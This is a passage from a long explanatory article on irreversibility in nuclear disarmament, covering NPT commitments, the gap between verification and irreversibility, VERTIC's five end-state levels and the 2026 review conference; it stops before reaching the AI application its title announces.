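# Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament: the principle, its verification and its application to AI

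## What does it mean for nuclear disarmament to be irreversible?

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction and eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Diplomats call a reduction irreversible when the country that made it could not readily undo it. The idea goes back to the last years of the Cold War, when American and Soviet negotiators were working out how to scrap missiles under treaty and each side wanted to know that the other's missiles would not come back. In 2000 the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the NPT, which has been in force since 1970 and which nearly every country has joined) agreed that the principle should apply to nuclear reductions generally. They have never said what a country has to do to satisfy it. Irreversibility usually appears beside two other principles, verification and transparency. In Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*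 (2024), the organisers of a British–Norwegian meeting called it the underdeveloped one of the three.

### What there is to give up

A country's nuclear weapons capability includes more than its weapons. *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) divides it into fissile material, delivery vehicles, and the infrastructure and people of the weapons complex.

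Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a weapon. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. Below 20% it is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and most reactor fuel is below 5%. Reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant has to separate chemically from the spent fuel. Both routes need large, specialised plants, so getting the material is usually the main obstacle for a country that wants a bomb.

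Delivery vehicles are the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia have decades of practice in destroying them and in checking that the other side has not resumed production. But Mayhew and colleagues point out that almost every delivery vehicle today can also carry conventional weapons. The main exceptions are American and Russian long-range strategic systems. A state that gave up its warheads would therefore probably keep many of its aircraft and missiles.

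That leaves the laboratories that design warheads, the factories that make and maintain them, and the people who know how. Mayhew and colleagues call these the "echoes" of a weapons programme. A government can close an institute quickly, but it cannot remove the knowledge, and the science of nuclear weapons is now decades old.

A government can retire a warhead in stages and stop at any of them. A deployed warhead sits on a missile or at a bomber base. Crews can remove it and store it intact. Technicians can then dismantle it by separating the fissile material from the high explosive and other components. The pit, which is the core of the weapon's first stage, often goes into storage at this point and can be reused in a new warhead. The last stage is disposition, which puts the fissile material into a form that makes it hard to recover for weapons. Operators can blend highly enriched uranium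 down to low-enriched uranium and burn it as reactor fuel. Plutonium can be used as reactor fuel or mixed with a material that makes recovery unattractive and then buried.

Governments often disagree about where along this path a reduction starts to count as irreversible. The Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, have told NPT conferences that cuts in deployment "cannot substitute for irreversible cuts". *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021), a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom for an NPT conference, notes that parties seldom mention irreversibility in connection with dismantling warheads or converting the material afterwards. They do mention the transfer of surplus material to civilian use under international inspection.

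### What the treaty asks, and what safeguards do

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All its other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, and under Article II they undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article IV protects every party's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The word "irreversibility" does not appear in the treaty. It entered NPT discussions through the review conferences, which are held about every five years.

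These articles are in slight tension. The most thorough way to keep a country from rebuilding its weapons would be to remove its enrichment and reprocessing plants along with its warheads, but those plants also serve civilian reactors. Norway and the United Kingdom conceded that extensive irreversibility measures might conflict with Article IV.

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state keeps a detailed account of its nuclear material and reports it to the agency, and inspectors check the account against what they find. Safeguards are meant to reveal the diversion of material to a weapon early enough for other countries to respond, but they do not physically prevent it. Non-nuclear-weapon states are obliged to accept safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear-weapon states have voluntarily placed parts of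 their civilian programmes under safeguards, to varying degrees and on looser terms.

### Why every reduction can be undone

Nearly all specialists agree with Mayhew and colleagues that, on a purely technical basis, no nuclear disarmament is truly irreversible. A state that accepts the political, economic and security consequences can reconstitute its weapons, meaning rebuild the capability after giving it up. The main reason is that the knowledge remains, but nuclear facilities and materials would probably remain too. Brookings' *Is a world without nuclear weapons really possible* argues that a world that had abolished nuclear weapons would most likely still be full of nuclear power plants and nuclear waste.

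Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament is the degree to which undoing a reduction would be costly, difficult, slow and likely to be detected. Specialists treat it as a matter of degree because no reduction is impossible to undo. In 2011 VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, proposed cost and difficulty as criteria and set out a scale of possible end states. In 2018 the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments that works on inspection methods, added the time that rebuilding would take and the likelihood that others would detect it. IAEA members were already making a similar argument about safeguards in the 1960s, when they said that economic as well as technical criteria should decide when material was "practically irrecoverable".

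If a government takes a warhead off its missile and puts it in a guarded store, it still has the warhead, the missile and the crews. Returning the warhead to the launcher is cheap and needs no factory. The work would take place on military bases, where outsiders would struggle to tell it from routine maintenance. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2002, allowed reductions of this kind. It limited deployed warheads but did not require either country to destroy any.

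Now suppose that the government dismantles the warhead, blends the uranium down and burns it in a power reactor. It can no longer use that uranium in a weapon. To get the warhead back, it must enrich new uranium or make new plutonium, fabricate a new pit and assemble a new weapon. If it has also torn down the plants that did this work, it must rebuild them. All of this takes time and money, and other governments may notice construction and procurement on that scale. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia blended down 500 tonnes of HEU from weapons and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Mayhew and Sokov, in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, date the irreversibility of that programme from when the fuel went into use in the reactors. Until then, an enrichment plant could have enriched the LEU again.

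However, Russia kept a large arsenal, more weapons uranium, and the factories, so it can still make warheads even though the 500 tonnes are permanently gone. How hard a reduction is to undo therefore depends on what the state still holds as well as on what it destroyed. For this reason, Mayhew and colleagues argue that complete disarmament would have to include the infrastructure behind the weapons.

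The warning other governments get is the rebuild time, from the decision to rebuild until the capability exists again, minus the time they take to notice. Suppose the rebuild time is two years. If other governments notice after six months, they have eighteen months of warning, but if they notice after twenty months, they have only four. A state can therefore make its disarmament more credible by destroying more, which lengthens the rebuild time, or by letting inspectors see more, which shortens the delay before anyone notices. Neither helps much if nobody is prepared to act on the warning. Mayhew and colleagues count the will to respond among the conditions for lasting disarmament, along with an international situation in which states do not want the weapons back, which they think is perhaps harder still to achieve.

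### Steps on the way, and a world without the weapons

Norway and the United Kingdom distinguished "irreversible steps towards disarmament" from "irreversibility in a nuclear-weapons-free world", a difference that the word "irreversibility" alone tends to obscure. They wrote that both matter and that one does not necessarily lead to the other.

Steps toward disarmament are reductions that states make while they still have arsenals, like the Russian uranium sale or France's 1996 decision to dismantle the plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte that had produced its weapons material. The question for each step is whether the reduction will last. Norway and the United Kingdom wanted states to work out at which stages irreversibility is practicable and desirable, and where some other standard would be better. They did not think every step needs to be as hard to undo as possible. They also sorted the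 measures that states have proposed into removing existing weapons and material, for example by blending down uranium, and restricting the capacity to produce more, for example by closing an enrichment plant.

A world with no nuclear weapons poses a different problem. A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) asked how anyone could ensure that no state would rearm during a future war if states had eliminated the weapons but kept the knowledge and the technology. A reversal would also matter more. Bringing back a hundred warheads hardly changes the balance between two countries that each have thousands, but a country that brings back ten when no other country has any may be able to dictate terms. So a cut that is hard enough to undo while arsenals are shrinking could be much too easy to undo once they are gone. Norway and the United Kingdom found little, if any, dedicated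 work in the NPT setting on how to make such a world last, but a large body of work on verification and transparency.

### Verification and transparency are different things

Verification is the checking, by inspectors or instruments, that a state has done what it promised. Transparency is the state's openness about what it has and what it is doing. A verified reduction can still be reversible, but the ideas are easy to confuse because documents from NPT conferences often list verification, transparency and irreversibility together.

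Disarmament measures can be verified without being irreversible. Under their voluntary agreements with the IAEA, nuclear-weapon states can place surplus weapons material under safeguards, where inspectors count it and can confirm that it is there. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear-weapon states that presses for disarmament, complained in 2012 that a state could still withdraw this material and use it in weapons. Norway and the United Kingdom left it to the nuclear-weapon states to decide what to submit, but reported the Coalition's view that submitted material should remain under safeguards.

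Conversely, a reduction can be hard to undo even though no treaty inspector confirmed it. France unilaterally dismantled its production plants, at an estimated total cost of €6 billion, of which it had spent €2 billion by the time it reported to the 2015 review conference. It was open about the work, so this was also transparency without treaty verification. South Africa was much less open. It dismantled its small arsenal before joining the NPT, with no international inspectors present, and the IAEA had to check the history afterwards. Anastasia Malygina and Tanya Ogilvie-White, in a volume from Uppsala University (2023), think the South African case has taught a good deal about verification but rather little about irreversibility, because it was voluntary and involved no collective commitment. A government can also be transparent without verification or irreversibility, by publishing the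 exact size of its stockpile while letting nobody in to check the figure and giving up no weapons.

Verification and irreversibility are not completely separate, however. If the chance of detection is one measure of irreversibility, verification contributes to it directly. An unverified reduction may be expensive and slow to undo, yet other states may get little warning that it is being undone. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, went further in 2011, arguing that irreversibility needs full transparency and intrusive verification. VERTIC accepted the connection that same year but wanted to keep the concepts separate because neither guarantees the other. Mayhew and Sokov allow that the parties to an agreement might even decide not to verify a given step.

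The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Its inspections ended after thirteen years, and the treaty continued without them until it collapsed in 2019. The scrapped missiles stayed scrapped, but no inspectors were checking for new ones. Mayhew and Sokov conclude that letting verification lapse may be risky. That seems right, though this case alone cannot show how much the lack of inspections mattered, because the two governments had also stopped using the commission they had set up to settle disputes.

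### Does anyone need a definition?

Everybody endorses the principle of irreversibility, but nobody has defined it, and experts disagree about whether a definition should come first. When CSIS, a Washington think tank, commissioned the essays in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, its first question was whether states need a shared vision of an irreversibly disarmed world.

Mayhew and colleagues collected views on whether irreversible disarmament needs a shared vision or definition. Rebecca Davis Gibbons thinks an agreed vision or definition is important for progress in the current diplomatic effort. Irma Arguello thinks irreversible disarmament is impossible without a clear and shared definition. David Santoro wants a shared vision but says it "need not be comprehensive or set in stone". Alice Spilman considers a single detailed vision "neither necessary nor possible" and thinks its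 absence leaves some useful room for manoeuvre. Hassan Elbahtimy, a co-author of the 2011 VERTIC study, would rather ask how to enhance irreversibility than how to achieve it totally, which makes it less important to settle exactly where irreversibility begins.

Ogilvie-White disputes that the principle is unclear, calling it "neither complicated nor ambiguous". In her chapter with Malygina, she explains that she takes the parties to have meant in 2000 that a reduction, once made, must not be reversed unless something equivalent or better replaces it. On this reading, the promise was about conduct from that day on, and it covered arms control treaties as much as plutonium. States then broke it, beginning with the collapse of the treaty limiting missile defences, and complaints that the concept was unclear came afterwards. Ogilvie-White and Malygina conclude that the main obstacles are geopolitical,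 though they admit that more research is needed. States interpret irreversibility so variously in their own papers that this counts against the claim that it was never ambiguous, but a definition would not have kept a government in a treaty it had decided to leave.

Others doubt that the search is worth the effort. Johann Kellerman has asked whether it diverts energy from disarmament itself, and John Gower and Christine Parthemore object that insisting on irreversibility limits progress to whatever the five nuclear-weapon states can agree on. Participants in a meeting reported by Wilton Park (2023) thought that a single definition would be hard to reach but that a shared vision was still worth having. They also noted that governments have abused vague terms in the non-proliferation regime, but that vagueness has also helped bring states into it.

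Past agreements offer some support for each side. The IAEA has worked for decades with the phrase "practically irrecoverable", which its members never formally defined, probably on purpose. Attempts to set exact technical criteria around 1990 failed because nuclear waste comes in too many forms and concentrations. This supports Spilman's position. But in 2000 the United States and Russia each undertook to dispose of 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium by an irreversible method, then disagreed over which methods were irreversible. By 2016 the agreement was suspended and the question was still open. Worsening relations were a large part of the reason, but the two countries also had different understandings of the word, which gave them one more thing to dispute. The important thing seems to be a definition narrow enough for its purpose. In 1994, for example, an American–Russian working group took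 irreversibility to mean that material declared surplus to military needs would not go into new weapons. Mayhew and colleagues expect any wider definition to come about in the same way, through governments negotiating a particular legal instrument.

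## What have the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed about irreversibility?

The parties to the NPT have agreed on irreversibility twice, in the final documents of the 2000 and 2010 review conferences. These conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a text. Norway and the United Kingdom count only four agreed final documents from the nine conferences held through 2015, and the word "irreversibility" first appeared in the third, in 2000. The 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences all failed to agree on a final document, so the 2010 document is the parties' most recent joint statement on the subject.

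### Step 5 of the 2000 document

In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Many non-nuclear-weapon states feared that the five nuclear-weapon states would feel free to keep their weapons permanently, and in 1998 eight governments formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for a firmer promise. By the 2000 conference the coalition had seven members (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden), and they negotiated much of the disarmament text directly with the five. The negotiations produced 13 practical steps, the best known of which is an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals.

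Step 5 reads in full, "The principle of irreversibility to apply to nuclear disarmament ..." It does not specify who is to apply the principle or how to test whether they have. Its scope is wide, because arms control includes limits on deployed forces and on missile defences. Ogilvie-White can therefore read the step as a promise about treaties as much as about material.

Diplomats had used the term "irreversibility" for some years in talks on the chemical weapons ban and on American–Russian reductions. In 2000 every party to the NPT accepted it, and they tied it to a legal duty by presenting the 13 steps as efforts to implement Article VI. The five nuclear-weapon states again linked irreversibility to Article VI in a joint statement to the 2010 conference, promising "concrete and credible steps towards irreversible disarmament".

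### What the 2010 action plan added

The 2010 conference adopted a plan of 64 actions. Four of them matter here, and only two of those use the word.

| Text | Addressed to | Strength | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 (2000) | Nobody named | "to apply" | Irreversibility in disarmament, arms control and reductions |
| Action 2 (2010) | All parties | Commitment | Irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out treaty obligations |
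| Action 16 (2010) | Nuclear-weapon states | Encouragement | Declare surplus fissile material to the IAEA and place it under international verification |
| Action 17 (2010) | All states | Encouragement | Support legally binding verification that ensures the "irreversible removal" of that material |
| Action 18 (2010) | All states that have not yet done so | Encouragement | Start dismantling plants that make fissile material for weapons, or converting them to peaceful use |

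Step 5 did not say who should apply the principle of irreversibility. Action 2 commits all parties to it, including the non-nuclear-weapon states. It also put irreversibility beside verification and transparency for the first time in an agreed final document. The parties did not explain what irreversibility means for a country that has no nuclear weapons to give up. Presumably its promise not to acquire them, and the safeguards that go with that promise, should also be hard to abandon.

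Actions 16 and 17 describe a procedure in which a nuclear-weapon state decides how much of its uranium and plutonium it no longer needs for military purposes, declares that amount to the IAEA, and puts it under verification. A legal arrangement, which states have still to develop, would then keep the material from returning to military use. The first step is the weak point, because each government designates its own surplus. Action 16 only encourages governments to declare the material "as appropriate", so one that designates nothing breaks no rule.

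Action 18 concerns the capacity to make more nuclear weapons. Norway and the United Kingdom observe that many states connect irreversibility with closing production plants, although neither step 5 nor the two actions that use the word mention such plants. The Non-Aligned states have asked for the conversion of all nuclear weapons production facilities "in an irreversible and verifiable manner", and for the same treatment of the remaining test sites. The European Union has cited France's closed plants as an example. Some governments therefore interpret the principle more broadly than the text agreed in 2010.

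### Does any of this bind anyone?

Article VI is binding law, but the legal status of the steps and actions is disputed. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, calls the undertaking of 2000 and the related pledges "solemn, negotiated legal commitments". Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, bases this on Article VI and on the International Court of Justice's 1996 conclusion that the negotiations the article requires must lead to nuclear disarmament. A more technical argument rests on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements among the parties about its interpretation or application. Every party accepted the list of steps to implement Article VI, so the list looks much like such an agreement.

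However, a final document does not amend the treaty. No parliament ratified it, and most of the 2010 plan encourages action rather than requiring it. Rauf reports that at the close of the 2026 conference, the American delegate told the other parties that this was "the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Rauf interprets this as a deliberate rejection of the bargain behind the NPT. Norway and the United Kingdom noted only that interpretations vary, and said they believe the steps and the plan remain valid.

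The dispute over whether the actions are binding may matter less for irreversibility than it seems to. Even if action 2 is binding, a court would have to work out what it required before deciding whether a government had broken it, and the action does not define irreversibility, set a deadline or list any measures. Action 18 is much more specific, but it only encourages states to act.

### How governments have reported on it

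The 2010 plan calls on parties to report regularly on what they have done, so their reports should show how they apply the principle. Norway and the United Kingdom reviewed these reports and found that very few gave any details.

In its 2015 report, the United States mentioned irreversibility twice, once in describing briefings that it and Russia had given the other nuclear-weapon states, and once in demanding the "complete, verifiable and irreversible denuclearization" of North Korea. Russia used the word once, to describe a path of reductions it was ready to continue "considering the strategic situation". China and the United Kingdom did not use it that year. In 2019, China used it when urging the countries with the largest arsenals to make deeper cuts, and the United Kingdom used it in connection with research on verification and with North Korea. Of the five, only France applied the word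 to its own work, on its Pacific test site and production plants.

Norway and the United Kingdom suggested that governments may be silent because they find the principle unclear or hard to report on, think reporting unnecessary, or have done nothing worth mentioning. The last reason cannot be the whole explanation. In the same 2015 reports, the United States and Russia described at length how they were disposing of uranium and plutonium from weapons, which is close to the subject of action 17, but neither called it irreversible. Perhaps they did not want to commit themselves to irreversibility, or perhaps the drafters did not think of it.

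Non-nuclear-weapon states mostly restated their commitment to action 2. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of such states that Australia and Japan set up in 2010, suggested in its reporting template that governments describe their national policy on irreversibility and the UN resolutions they support. Canada listed resolutions it had co-sponsored, and Australia listed its support for the nuclear test ban treaty and for IAEA safeguards. These reports are evidence that the states favour the principle, but they contain little about what applying it would involve.

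Governments have been far more specific about North Korea. In 2019 seventy countries called on it to abandon all its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, "as well as all associated programmes", completely, verifiably and irreversibly. No agreed NPT document contains such a comprehensive call for irreversibility by the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The complaint about voluntary safeguards

Each nuclear-weapon state has a voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA, under which it lists civilian facilities that inspectors may choose to visit. The New Agenda Coalition has complained that material declared surplus can leave safeguards again under these agreements. In 2013 the Initiative added that some of them also let a government remove whole facilities from the list when it thinks this necessary, and called such terms inconsistent with action 2.

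The wording of Action 16 strongly supports the complaint. Verification under Action 16 is meant to ensure that surplus material "remains permanently outside military programmes", and a government that is free to take the material back whenever it chooses has not given that assurance. Other governments would probably learn of a withdrawal, but it would be quick and inexpensive.

The closest a nuclear-weapon state has come to replying is the position Britain took with Norway, that nuclear-weapon states decide what material they submit to safeguards. That answers the demand that they submit more material, but not the coalition's objection to their withdrawing it. Defenders of the present terms could also cite action 30 of the 2010 plan, in which all the parties, including those now objecting, asked for wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states "under the relevant voluntary offer safeguards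 agreements". The parties had accepted the voluntary basis, at least until nuclear weapons are eliminated, when action 30 would apply full safeguards everywhere.

### What the Prohibition Treaty says

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has the most demanding language on irreversibility that any group of states has put into law. The treaty received 122 votes in 2017 and has been in force since January 2021. Because it bans nuclear weapons outright, it has to provide for countries that have them or once did.

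Under Article 2 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a joining state declares whether it used to have nuclear weapons and eliminated its programme, including "the elimination or irreversible conversion of all nuclear-weapons-related facilities". Under Article 4, a state that had weapons after 7 July 2017, the day of the vote on the treaty, and got rid of them before joining must cooperate with an international authority in verifying that the elimination of its programme is irreversible. A state that joins with its weapons must take them off operational status at once and destroy them under a legally binding plan with a deadline. In 2022 the parties set that deadline at ten years, with a possible extension. States in either position must also accept IAEA safeguards. South Africa disarmed long before 2017, so it had to make a declaration but did not need new verification.

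The NPT texts apply the word "irreversible" to measures in general and to surplus material. The Prohibition Treaty applies it to a whole weapons programme, expressly including its facilities, and requires its parties to comply, while the 2010 plan mostly encourages them to. But the Prohibition Treaty doesn't define the word either. "Irreversible conversion" is particularly awkward because an enrichment plant that switches from weapons uranium to reactor fuel still has its centrifuges, and the treaty does not specify what more its owner would have to do. The treaty also leaves the parties to choose the verifying authority.

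Rauf counts 99 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of them a nuclear-weapon state, and notes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states has attended its meetings, even as an observer. The firmest commitment to irreversible disarmament therefore binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons to eliminate.

### A conversation among the willing

In their 2021 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom called for a dialogue on how to apply the principle in practice. They held it largely outside the NPT, in meetings between 2022 and 2025 at Wilton Park, a British foreign ministry conference centre, where diplomats could try out ideas without negotiating a text. The participants preferred a shared vision to a single definition. Governments have kept to this approach in later diplomacy, asking for a "common understanding" without defining irreversibility.

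The public side of the effort was a series of joint statements to NPT meetings. The UK government's *First Preparatory Committee for the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* contains the first, which Norway delivered in August 2023 for itself, Austria, Mexico and the United Kingdom. By spring 2025 there were thirty sponsors, and Norway's *Joint Statement on the principle of Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* went further. It said that states "should" explore the principle further, where the 2023 text had said "could". It described irreversibility as a spectrum of mutually reinforcing elements, including legal, economic, social, political and technical measures, for making reconstitution as difficult as possible. It accepted that the capacity to make nuclear weapons cannot fall to zero, but insisted that states can irreversibly eliminate the weapons themselves.

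Norway delivered nearly the same statement on behalf of 39 states at the 2026 Review Conference. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Nigeria and Ukraine were among the newcomers, and Ecuador was no longer in the group. Britain was still the only nuclear-weapon state among them. Of the New Agenda Coalition's present members, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had joined, but Egypt and South Africa had not.

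Two passages look like concessions made to attract such a broad list of sponsors. In one, the sponsors deny that work on irreversibility is a precondition for starting to disarm, which guards against a nuclear-weapon state delaying because the concept is not ready. They also say that the dialogue should focus on what the nuclear-weapon states do. In the other, they call disarmament "significantly more irreversible" when a legally binding obligation on total elimination underpins it. Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which belong to the Prohibition Treaty, can take that as support for the treaty. Britain rejects the treaty, but the sentence does not name it and could as easily refer to a future agreement.

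A working paper followed, titled "The principle of irreversibility in nuclear disarmament" (NPT/CONF.2026/WP.71). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists multiple states as its sponsors and dates it 21 May, the day before the conference ended. It is probably the written form of the joint statement.

### The conferences of 2022 and 2026

The two latest review conferences both failed over other matters. In August 2022 the president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, proposed a 35-page draft. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Member State Reactions* (2022), Russia blocked it over its passages on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied since March. According to the joint statements, delegations there expressed interest in a common understanding of irreversibility and in exchanging information about it, but without an agreed document they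 were not committed to either. Preparatory meetings have not produced an agreement either. A summary of the 2024 meeting, which the United Nations (2024) issued as a working paper, recalls the need to apply the three principles, but WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026) records that Russia insisted on a footnote saying the chair's summary was not a consensus text.

In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 6 May, less than two weeks after the conference opened. An anonymous comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), quotes this "zero draft" and the next version. The wording below is provisional because the comparison's host page labels it user-made and unverified, and its paragraph numbers are sometimes inconsistent. A companion comparison of the next two versions matches the quotations by Hassan Elbahtimy, who followed the conference in New York,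 wherever they overlap.

The zero draft had two paragraphs on irreversibility. The first reaffirmed the parties' commitment to irreversibility, verifiability and transparency and stressed their application by the nuclear-weapon states. The second recalled that irreversibility needed further work and encouraged the building of "a common understanding of the application of irreversibility measures", closely following a recommendation in the joint statements. The first revision, of 13 May, restored the verb of action 2, again committing the parties "to apply" the principles. According to the companion comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document*, the second revision, of 17 May, kept the wording of the reaffirmation but moved it from the numbered paragraphs into the preamble, which introduces the parties' conclusions and is not itself one of them. The comparison lists no change to the paragraph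 on further work.

Viet then cut the text in half. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) counts 93 operative and 19 preambular paragraphs in the second revision, and 45 and 7 in the third, of 21 May. It is unclear whether irreversibility remained in the text. Neither Elbahtimy nor Rauf mentions it in describing the last two drafts, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) does not list it among the language that Viet removed or the language he kept.

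According to the UN account, the last draft dropped the passages on dismantling or converting fissile material plants and on moratoriums on producing such material. The passage on plants was the successor to action 18 of 2010, and the first revision had already softened its verb from "calls on" to "encourages", the verb used in 2010. Rauf adds that the late drafts only "recalled" the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010, which earlier drafts had reaffirmed. If the parties had adopted the last draft, they would have said less about production plants than they agreed in 2010.

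The third revision of the draft would have given each nuclear-weapon state its own session at review conferences, with other governments sending questions beforehand. Those governments could have asked the five how they apply action 2, which their written reports rarely explain. But according to Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the last draft confined the sessions to the next review cycle, moved them into a "private plenary" and dropped the promise of interactive discussion.

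Sources disagree about the code on that last draft. Elbahtimy and Rauf call it CRP.4, and Elbahtimy takes the new number as a sign that Viet regarded the text as nearly final. The UN account gives NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2/Rev.4, as does Viet in the automatic transcript of that morning's session, the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). They all describe the same deletions, so they mean the same document. CRP.2/Rev.4 is the safer reference because the president read it out from the chair. The secretariat may have first circulated the draft as CRP.4, the next free number after the conference's procedural report, CRP.3, and then renumbered it.

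Viet never put the draft to a decision. The United States wanted a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", Iran refused to be singled out, and on 22 May Viet announced that there was no agreement. The conference did schedule the next review conference for 2031 and its first preparatory session for 10 to 21 July 2028 in Vienna. The 39 states had asked the conference to set aside time for irreversibility in this new cycle. With no agreed outcome, their request has no formal standing, so they will have to make it again in Vienna.

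## How much would a state have to give up, and what does each further step achieve?

Two studies describe how far a state could go in giving up its nuclear capability. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, written for VERTIC by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011), describes five conditions a country could remain in after dismantling its last warhead. Mayhew and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, assessed nine steps that start while a country still has its weapons, and asked governments for their views on the steps.

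### Five end states

Cliff and colleagues call the five conditions end states and number them as levels. At every level, a country has no nuclear weapons, but at the lower levels it keeps more of what it would need to build them again. The levels are based on fissile material and leave out missiles and aircraft, partly because a government could use even a civilian aircraft to deliver a weapon. To see what each level would involve, Cliff and colleagues invented three countries. Country A resembles the recognised nuclear-weapon states. It has 129 warheads, separate enrichment plants for military and civilian use, a reactor and a reprocessing plant that produce plutonium for weapons, and a nuclear power station.

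At Level 1, Country A dismantles its warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons. It keeps the pits, and it may keep the plants too, either idle or switched to civilian work. To rearm, it would only have to assemble warheads around the old pits. An idle plant that has been maintained could also restart soon after a political decision, so the authors suggest disabling it. Neglect can partly disable a plant, as happened when a fuel plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, fell into disrepair during a freeze on production. Filling the key rooms with concrete is more effective, and can make building a new plant cheaper than repairing the old one. However, North Korea's later disablement work at Yongbyon aimed to delay a restart by only about a year.

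At Level 2, Country A also destroys the pits. It would have to make new ones to rebuild a warhead, but it would still have its other HEU and plutonium to make them from, and its pit factory unless it had closed that too.

Destroying pits takes time, and a government that changed its mind halfway could put the remaining ones straight back into warheads. Cliff and colleagues therefore recommend a stopgap called pit stuffing, proposed by the American specialist Matthew Bunn. Modern pits are hollow, with a narrow tube that lets in tritium gas to boost the explosion. Technicians would push steel wire through the tube until a tangle filled the hollow, so the surrounding explosives could no longer compress the pit enough to sustain a chain reaction. To undo this, a state would have to cut the pit open and remake it. Bunn thought a state could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks.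 Inspectors could confirm the work from a gamma-ray image of about one square inch of the pit, which would reveal little about the design. Bunn also wanted experts to try to defeat the method before anyone relied on it.

At level 3, Country A destroys all its HEU and separated plutonium, including material that was never in a weapon, and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, as non-nuclear-weapon states do. It keeps working enrichment and reprocessing plants for its civilian nuclear industry. To rearm, it would have to produce new material, either by breaking safeguards at a plant that inspectors know or by building a secret one, and then make pits. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons if operators run the process for longer. Each further stage of enrichment takes less effort than the one before, so much of the work is already done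 by the time the uranium is fit for a power station.

At Level 4, Country A also gives up its enrichment and reprocessing plants, including the civilian ones. It keeps its power reactor, uranium mine and fuel factory, and buys enriched uranium abroad. To make weapons material, it would first have to build a new plant, which would take years and which other governments would have a good chance of noticing.

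At Level 5, a state removes all its nuclear facilities, including reactors, and returns the sites to green fields. To rearm, Country A would have to start again from mining and, if enough years had passed, train a new workforce. Cliff and colleagues think this would take at least several years but probably no more than a decade, based on how long the existing nuclear-weapon states took to develop their first weapons in dedicated military programmes. So an industrial country that gave up everything nuclear, including its electricity from reactors, might still be able to rearm in about ten years. Cliff and colleagues concede that Level 5 may well be unrealistic.

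### The same level in different countries

The other two invented countries show that the same level can have quite different effects. Country B is a developing country outside the NPT with 76 weapons, all made from plutonium. It has never enriched uranium, and it imports fuel for its two power reactors. At Level 4 it would lose its reprocessing plant and would have to drop a plan to make fuel at home for two more reactors. Country A has mastered centrifuges and could build more of them, whereas Country B would need to import precision equipment. Level 4 would therefore probably last longer in Country B.

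Country C is a non-nuclear-weapon state that broke its promise and secretly built ten bombs from HEU. The main difficulty is knowing whether the government has declared everything, since any hidden stock would escape destruction. The paper suggests that Country C might have to accept wider inspection rights to keep its enrichment plant for civilian use. Delivery vehicles could also matter more in this case, because the country has only one squadron of light bombers able to carry its bombs.

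Closing plants does little to slow a state that still has tonnes of HEU or plenty of intact pits, so Cliff and colleagues conclude that countries should deal with material and production plants as early as possible, before they reach zero warheads. They imagine a state that dismantles its last warhead and a year later gets a new leader who wants the weapons back. If the government had only just decided to destroy its stocks and plants, little of that work would be finished. If it had closed the plants decades earlier and used up the stocks as it cut its arsenal, the new leader would have almost nothing to start from.

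### Nine steps

The Vienna Center's study begins earlier, with warheads still on missiles. Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at two American national laboratories, did the technical analysis, drawing partly on VERTIC's levels. For most steps, he estimated how long a state would need to reverse them, counting it as rearmed once it had produced at least ten weapons. The study then rated each step's effect on irreversibility as limited, moderate or significant.

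According to VCDNP (2025), Mayhew said at the launch that the team had assessed how difficult each step is to reverse and how feasible it is to verify. The study publishes ratings only for difficulty of reversal. It discusses feasibility in prose, which the last column below summarizes.

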